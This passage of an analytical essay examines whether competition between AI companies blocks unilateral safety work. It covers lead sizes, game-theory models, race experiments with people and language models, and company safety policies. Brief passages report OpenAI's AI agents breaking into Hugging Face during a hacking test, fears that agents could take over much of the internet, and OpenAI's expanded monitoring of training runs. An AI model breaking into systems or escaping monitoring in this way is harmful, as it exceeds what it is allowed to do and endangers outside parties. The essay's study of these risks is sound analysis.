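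All these leads are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 points, a range equal to five and a half months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. The best score also rose by 11.5 points between 9 June and 9 November 2026, about twice the usual rate. At that pace, a 5-point lead equals 2.2 months of progress instead of 4.3. The abilities most useful for AI research may matter most for who wins, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

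The lead that matters is the one a company has when its systems are close to dangerous. Today's leads are a guide to it only if the order and pace of the race stay roughly the same.

### How long alignment would take

The extra year or two that Amodei wants would have to come before models reach critical capabilities, and researchers would have to spend it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have enough of the relevant abilities and faults for extra time to be useful.

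Amodei also thinks time is short. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

His "year or two" is a judgment about a slowdown of the whole industry, and he promises only a large reduction in risk, so complete safety could take longer. But he runs a company that would benefit if its competitors had to slow down too, and a rough figure in an essay is weak evidence of how long the research would take.

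Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, asks how much time different levels of political support would provide. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled transition to powerful AI. Support from the US government might provide one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead, which he puts at two to nine months, and would aim to hand work over to AI systems quickly, by methods that might be "janky". With hardly any support, a small team inside a company would have to do what it could with limited computing power.

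These are estimates of the time available, and alignment might need more or less. The records in the table lasted a median of about two months, which is at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for a single company, and all of them lasted less than half his upper figure of nine months.

Yudkowsky's 2017 rule also adds at least two years to a long project, and Lifland estimates many extra years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives no figure, but he wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

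Nobody has measured this cost on a completed project, because nobody has aligned a system of this kind. People mostly agree that the work is unfinished, but there is little evidence about whether it needs six more months or ten more years.

### Which costs exceed the limit

A leader can do k months of safety work on its own if its rival's enmity is no higher than Δ/k. The table gives this maximum for three leads within the recent range. Where the maximum is 1, the leader can do the work no matter how much its rival minds losing.

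| Time spent on safety | Lead of two weeks | Lead of two months | Lead of four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Three months | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Six months | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One year | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Two years | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Ten years | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The argument doesn't apply to filters, security or testing laboratories, as long as a company can pay for them without slowing its research. Almost any lead is also long enough to allow a 14-day wait before using a new model for research. The race therefore doesn't excuse companies that neglect these measures.

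Delays of one to five months are close to the limit of what a company can bear alone. With a two-month lead, a company can do so for a six-week delay. In Lifland's model, a rule requiring a 60- to 90-day wait for each new AI model would cause a total delay of about two to five months. The same company could bear a two-month delay alone against any rival, but a five-month delay only if the rival's enmity were 0.4 or less. It makes sense that Anthropic adopted a short wait by itself and asked for a law to impose a longer one.

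OpenAI's experience also suggests that a leading company can pause briefly without losing its lead. Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which took the top score on Epoch's index. However, the pause covered only parts of OpenAI's work on new models, and Astra may have been nearly finished when the pause began.

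If alignment takes a year or two, the argument probably holds. A company with a two-month lead could spend a year on safety only if its rival's enmity were 0.17 or less, and two years only if it were 0.08 or less. The break-even test permits delay in slightly more cases. With an enmity of 0.5 and equally risky rivals, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut a company's risk from 30% to 1% and each month multiplied the odds by only 1.08. If each month doubled the odds, the delay would not be worthwhile however safe the system became.

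Someone who thinks disaster could mean human extinction should find coming second trivial by comparison, so a very low enmity isn't absurd. At an enmity of 0.04, a two-month lead would let a company spend more than four years on safety. Many leaders of AI companies say publicly that they fear such disasters, yet none of their companies behaves as if it had years to spare. The leaders may care more about winning than they admit, or think disaster less likely than their warnings suggest. They may also expect their rivals to be reckless, in which case their own low enmity doesn't help.

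Nobody has measured enmity, and company executives have good reasons to misreport it. A wrong estimate of enmity could change the threshold more than any plausible error in the size of leads. Doubling a two-month lead doubles the time a company can spend on safety, while lowering the rival's enmity from 0.8 to 0.08 multiplies that time by ten.

Alignment could also come to take less time. With a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, a company can spend four months on safety. In those four months, it could do what would take a year at today's pace if AI systems made alignment research three times as fast, or two years if they made it six times as fast. But the same systems would speed up its rival. If capability research also became three times as fast, the rival could close a two-month gap in about 20 days, and the company would be no more able to finish the alignment work than before. Faster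 alignment research would defeat the argument only if AI sped it up much more than capability research.

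## When shared danger slows a race without an agreement

One company could take on several years of alignment work if its rivals did not carry on at full speed. They might slow down to avoid a disaster that would ruin every company, including the reckless ones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" in January 2026 to the question of whether he would call for a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. Fudenberg and Koh quote him in *Racing to Ruin*, along with Amodei, who said he would prefer that too, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. If companies with such preferences can slow down together without an agreement, then step 4 of the argument, the claim that rivals will not pay for safety unprompted, is false.

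### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, works out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its development so far. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed, and determines how much capability is safe. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each unit of a firm's capability raises its profit at a rate α (alpha), and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β (beta).

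If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If they pace, advancing along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate but exposes them to the hazard. Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh relate the firms' choice to the size of an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value to the firms.

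| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the growth each firm gives up when both slow to the speed of safety. If the hazard is smaller than that growth, the extra growth is worth the danger, and either firm can get it by racing, whatever its rival does.

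The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up when it slows alone. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Only the leading system is dangerous, so the leader can remove the hazard for a while by slowing to the speed of safety. The leader then gives up (1 − g)α of growth, which is more than the lower cutoff because the rival doesn't slow in return. If the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing even though its rival keeps racing.

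For example, suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. At a constant hazard of 7% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing together is worth 8.3 times. Both firms would rather pace together, but if each expects the other to race, both race.

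A small loss can be enough to deter a firm from slowing first. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows against a rival that always races loses about 1.5% of its expected profits. Two evenly matched firms in the same example would gain 16% by slowing together.

In the middle region, pacing lasts because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to race too, and would then lose the safe profits. The firms need no contract if both prefer pacing to racing and each will race forever once the other departs from the common pace.

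Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, and a hazard of 7% would rule out the race. More patient firms also find it easier to pace if the hazard grows during a race, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years.

Shared danger is less likely to slow a race if capability is already above the threshold, because the systems that exist stay dangerous during a pause. At the 7% hazard, two firms that are level gain from pausing only if safety research would catch up within about 20 months. If it would take longer, as it may if alignment is already several years behind, they race on, although they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

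### What rivals cannot see

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know for some time that a company has sped up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between finishing a model and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, a one-year lag would let the firm gain the equivalent of half a year of full-speed development, which it would keep after its rival began to race.

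Restraint can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the example, pacing can last with a lag of up to about 4.7 years at a hazard of 7%, one year at 5.5%, and two and a half months at 5.1%. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag. This version of the model uses a weaker test of stability. Under that test, racing together is also stable at every hazard, because a firm level with its rivals doesn't reduce the danger by slowing alone.

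Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the firms. Such evaluators could make restraint easier without limiting any firm's speed.

*Racing to Ruin* covers a case in which stopping is permanent and only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the time the hazard outweighs the profit from further progress. But if each firm learns this only after a long enough delay, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

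The outcome also depends on trust in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

A firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, while much faster monitoring restores it.

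### How much danger a month of delay must remove

Gan reaches a more pessimistic result. In the baseline case, three labs race from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to use for capability research. If any lab's system causes a catastrophe, all three labs lose their stakes. Otherwise, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

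A slower race gives safety knowledge more time to grow. Gan calculates how much hazard another month of delay has to remove before a lab will accept it, counting the hazard that would disappear if every lab took that month. For a racing lab, the minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab, the minimum is only r.

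In the baseline, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab because it is paid sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning improve. The lab therefore needs a gain of 2.75% to accept a month's delay. Its own system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay by every lab would have to remove three times as much, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning and the labs count the whole hazard, so removing 0.25% is enough.

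Removing 8.3% of hazard in this sense multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1.086, which would raise a 25% chance to just over 27%. A racing lab would not accept a month's delay for a smaller improvement.

Racing labs finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, they finish in 30 months and have a 47% chance.

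The labs race because they are competing for a prize and because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance of the prize.

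Labs could also slow down without a rule on speed if they published all their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab's system, so each would bear all the danger it added. In the model, they slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

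### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs cuts its research share and the others choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if every lab adopts the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

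In each case, one lab's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what a common rule would. Most of this effect comes directly from the lab's own restraint. If the rivals had not reacted in the first case, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61%. Their slowdown therefore removed about four more percentage points.

Shared danger produces some restraint here without an agreement, but that restraint isn't guaranteed. When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and extra speed may improve its chances less. With N nearly equal labs, rivals respond to a small cut in one lab's speed by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times a lab's basic value, and they speed up if it is less. The threshold is 3 for three labs and 15 for five. Gan's baseline is at the threshold, so a small cut by one lab initially has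 no effect on the others.

Labs can also offset safety improvements by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay would then remove less danger, so labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%. The chance would fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the gain would be lost. A rule that made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, would raise the research share to 75% and leave a 54% chance of catastrophe. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which leaves speed to each company, will not slow the race.

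The labs in the model earn no income from customers. A real company might speed up less than they do, because it would lose revenue if it took computing power away from its customers.

### What drives Gan's figures

These are scenarios, not forecasts. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month period both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets κ to fit an assumed research share, so the 8.3% figure is the value of a month's delay at that share, and the model attributes to the contest whatever the other causes can't explain. This shows how strong the contest would have to be, but not that it is this strong in reality.

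The results are very sensitive to κ. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would use 8% of their computing power for research, take about 29 months and have a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, the share used for research would rise to 95% and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%. A market in which late arrivals could still win customers would therefore be much safer, even if nobody agreed to slow down.

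The results also depend on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, Gan's method gives a minimum of 1.7% for a racing lab instead of 8.3%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the improvement, averaged over both orders of removal. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed research share. If safety knowledge didn't grow with time, even a common rule would not slow the labs.

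### Why the models disagree

In both papers, a greater danger gives competitors more reason to slow down. The papers differ mainly in whether competitors can respond to each other. In Gan's paper, labs set their research shares once. If all of them promised to use the common share, each would gain by breaking the promise, because the others couldn't respond by speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that breaks away can start a race that leaves it worse off.

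That model also gives firms a completely safe speed, while Gan's labs face some danger at any speed. Its firms earn profits throughout, so slowing down only reduces their growth, whereas a lab in Gan's model risks losing a single prize. Real companies do see each other's releases and change their plans, so Gan's assumption of a one-time choice is too pessimistic. But a company that expected winning the race to bring a decisive prize would have little reason to care how its rival responded later.

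*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contradicts both, concluding that greater danger doesn't restrain a race at all. Suppose a system has a one in five chance of causing a disaster, whoever deploys it. A company that deploys first has a four in five chance of enjoying the prize. If its rival deploys first, the company wins nothing and faces the same chance of disaster. Because the expected harm is the same either way, the company prefers to go first by the same margin whether the harm from a disaster would be ten times the value of the prize or a thousand times.

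This reasoning is sound if somebody is certain to deploy. If the rival would wait as long as the company does, nobody deploys while the company waits, so the disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting. The paper acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation at high risk in a game where players choose before a race begins. Its own game starts with the race under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. So whether shared danger restrains competitors depends largely on whether they still believe their rivals might stop.

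### When competitors disagree about the danger

Companies act on the hazard they believe in, so if one firm badly underestimates it, both can end up racing even when the other knows the true figure. Suppose the true hazard in the two-firm example is 12% a year, high enough to rule out racing if both firms know it, but one firm thinks it is 3%. By that firm's estimate, racing together is worth 12.5 times its current yearly profit and pacing together only 10 times, so it races whatever the other does. Once the better-informed firm has fallen behind, slowing down no longer reduces the danger, because only the leading system is dangerous, so it has every reason to race too.

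In Gan's model, a worried lab can remove only its own share of the danger. Gan cites median estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, 25% from a group of forecasters, and 75% from the AI Futures Project, though these estimates cover different periods and conditions. If racing carries a 10% chance, another month of delay at the baseline research share removes only 0.63% of hazard. A racing lab would refuse that delay even with no prize to win, because it would still need a month to remove at least 0.75%. At 5%, a month removes 0.31%, which is still more than the 0.25% needed to justify a common rule. Someone who thinks the danger is small could therefore consistently refuse to slow down alone and still vote for a rule that slows everyone.

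Roussel and colleagues' model allows a similar split between states. In it, racing means accepting a 15% chance of losing control. If the leader fears disaster and the state behind it does not, the leader may pause while the other races for a small chance to overtake, an outcome they call "Subversion". They argue that a voluntary pause is becoming more likely because people now perceive more risk. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause with more than 30,000 signatures, and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This shows that many people are worried, but it is only weak evidence that the people who decide how fast to develop AI are. The race continued after the letter.

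### Whether racing is in a racer's own interest

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if the danger is high enough, a country that races acts against its own interest, even if it is likely to win. At first they grant the main assumption of those who favor racing, that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs in three steps.

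| What happens | Payoff to a country in the original dilemma | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change reflects the variety of possible disasters. Besides losing control of a misaligned system, the paper lists deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from finishing first, the gradual transfer of power to AI, and a series of disruptions that ends in collapse. Solving alignment would remove only the first. A race also weakens safety research. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study or use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. And testing that reveals a dangerous system helps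 little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

The second change reflects doubts about the prize. To dominate its rival, a country might need AI that is many generations ahead, not just slightly better. The rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the gap became that large. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a large gap would be more likely, but so would a loss of control, in which case nobody would win.

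The argument depends mostly on the third change, which favours cooperation. Without it, racing is still never worse than restraint, and is better if there is any chance that the rival races. Adding it makes restraint better for a country that thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to refrain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, so the exact fraction means little. The benefits they add for cooperation depend partly on agreements that countries can verify and enforce, so their argument supports seeking an agreement more than it shows that countries would slow down without one.

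One objection to holding back is that a rival may race anyway, and in all four versions a country whose rival races does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself, because this convinces the rival that restraint is hopeless. They also note that a disaster such as human extinction could be far worse than a rival's victory. If so, even the bottom two rows might change places, which would mean a country should hold back whatever its rival did.

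*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges advocates of racing to say what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two before its rival. If it waited while the rival caught up, it would have taken the risks of a race for a temporary advantage. To make the advantage last, it would have to stop the rival, and few advocates explain how. A temporary lead could still be worth something if the winner used it for safety work or to negotiate from a stronger position.

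### Whether AI is a race at all

The blogger Scott Alexander questions the argument's first step, that arriving first is very valuable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he points out that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but didn't let any country rule the others, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where being behind means having a slightly worse version.

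The exception, in his view, is an AI that improves itself so fast that a lead of months becomes overwhelming within days. In that case, developers would have no time to correct its faults between versions, so alignment would matter even more. He objects to people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises alignment, but treat its development as a decisive race when someone proposes a delay.

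A reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that those technologies did involve races. The reader said that America led in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included two world wars, and that by the second the American army relied on trucks while the German army still relied heavily on horses. Others answered that Germany had less industry and less oil, so winning a race to develop cars would not have helped it much. The first reader also argued that a large lead gives a country room to work on safety, as America's lead in nuclear technology did.

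Alexander's argument works better against a race between countries than one between companies. A company doesn't need to rule the world to gain from being first, and a few months of extra customers may be enough to make it hurry. His exception has also become harder to dismiss. He doubted that AI could soon improve itself that quickly, because computing power was often the limit. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 thought their companies might be close to automating AI research.

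## Whether competition has made people and companies cut safety

Models of races predict what competitors will do if they understand the game and care only about its payoffs. Real people and companies may behave differently. In 2026, researchers had people and language models play a simple game about an AI race. AI companies' safety policies, and how they have tested and released their models, also provide evidence.

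### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an online experiment that recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6.

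From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

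The researchers had planned to test whether people would be more careful at a cap of 90% than at 60%. They found no sign of this, as the two groups' averages differed by only about 3% of a standard deviation. They later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. (One of the paper's captions reverses this difference, but the regressions and the discussion agree on its direction.) Participants' taste for risk, measured by choices between gambles before the race, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

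The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship disappeared or reversed. In a simpler analysis that gave position a single average effect, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Some of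 this difference would be expected even if position had no influence, because players who choose Unsafe more often move faster and so tend to be ahead.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely. The effect of the rival's last move is strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But each player's choices depended on everything both had done so far, so the experiment doesn't isolate the influence of a single move.

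### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played the same game. The two studies share two authors. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
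| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

For people and Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was its position in the race, and the rival's last move hardly mattered. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the cap was low and almost never when it was high, while people's choices changed much less with the cap.

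The wording of the instructions could affect the models' choices more than competition did. In some games, Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the head of the company as cautious or fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had no such consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

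A model can choose a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The seven models are more recent and may do better, but their choices could still reflect the wording of the game as much as strategy.

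Neither experiment included a version of the game without a rival, so neither can show that competition makes players more reckless than they would be alone. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the winner, while the disasters that coordination is meant to prevent would hurt everyone. And a company's decisions involve more than one person making a quick choice for points, since it has lawyers, customers and safety staff, some of whom may resign if it cuts corners. The human experiment is best read as evidence that people tend to act recklessly when their rival does, even if the two have only just met.

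### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The largest AI companies publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Three of these policies allow for the possibility that a rival is less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done so and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a reckless rival raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

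Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The promise to stay above the rival's level limits how far OpenAI's standards could fall. However, that rival would be the least careful company with a dangerous model, so the limit could be very low.

Several passages in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, allow its safety decisions to depend on rivals. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If those models are as capable and poorly protected, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It applies this reasoning to misuse by customers but not to the danger that a model has harmful aims of its own. The distinction makes sense because a terrorist who can already get help from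 a rival's model gains little from Google's, whereas a rival's misaligned model doesn't reduce the danger from Google's own.

Google may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others use for similar models. Google recommends much stronger security for an AI that could do the work of any of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier called security a collective action problem, because one company's protection is worth much less if others leave similar models exposed. Unlike OpenAI in its clause, Google does not promise in these passages to announce a relaxation or to remain stricter than the rival. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the policy more generally for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

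Anthropic went further and withdrew a promise. Its original policy required it to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this requirement with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

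Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research:

- If it has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

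The first promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in the 2013 race model, who uses a lead to improve safety. The second resembles that of a player who chooses Safe as long as the rival does. Neither promise applies when the race is close and one rival is careless. According to the argument for coordination, these are the most dangerous conditions. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing then, but it doesn't promise to.

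According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also gave a lack of effective regulation as a reason. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

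This is the clearest documented case of an AI company weakening a safety commitment because of competition. But Anthropic writes that the situation it wants to prepare for "has not yet arisen". It was therefore reacting to a race it expected, and the policy change doesn't show that it had made any model less safe. Anthropic also gives reasons other than competition. It says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need, and that the fixed lists in its earlier policy were too rigid. It might have dropped some of those requirements even without competitors.

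### Shorter tests and missing reports

What companies do with their models matters more than their policies. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now had days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. In the framework, OpenAI explains that it now releases improved models more often and needs tests that can keep up, with deeper checks from time to time.

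Automation can save time without making tests worse. A program can ask a model thousands of known dangerous questions overnight. But automation is less useful for finding kinds of danger nobody has thought of, and the experts who look for new problems need time to learn how a model behaves. If a company cuts their work from months to days, it will probably find fewer of these problems, even if it runs more tests in total.

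Some safety reports have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report because, it said, the model was not at the frontier of AI capability. Writing up tests that a company has already run takes little time, so competition is a weak excuse for leaving out the report. If the tests were unfinished, competition would better explain the missing report, and the omission would be more serious.

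A more recent case is in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, in July. OpenAI says the team remains. Even if OpenAI did reorganise the team, this would be evidence of less safety work only if the people or their tasks were gone.

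According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had mainly monitored its most advanced training runs and the models its own staff used, because it thought these were the most dangerous. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools such as a web browser. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all such training and tests for its stronger models.

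By OpenAI's account, it misjudged where the danger was. Expense may have influenced that judgment, since the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it watches. But OpenAI accepted the expense once it saw the danger, even though no rival had promised to do the same. So competition had not made adequate monitoring too expensive.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

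OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. Its GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, led Epoch AI's index until Fable 5 overtook it. Fable 5 then held first place until September. Anthropic had kept selling its weaker models and released a new one, Claude Opus 4.8, in late May. Anthropic may have missed the chance to lead the public rankings two months sooner, and it presumably lost some sales, but it did not fall behind for long.

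This is good evidence against the strongest form of step 4, that no company makes sacrifices for safety unless its rivals do. Anthropic accepted a two-month delay without any promise from its competitors. It also took a risk, because it could not know in April how strong OpenAI's next model would be.

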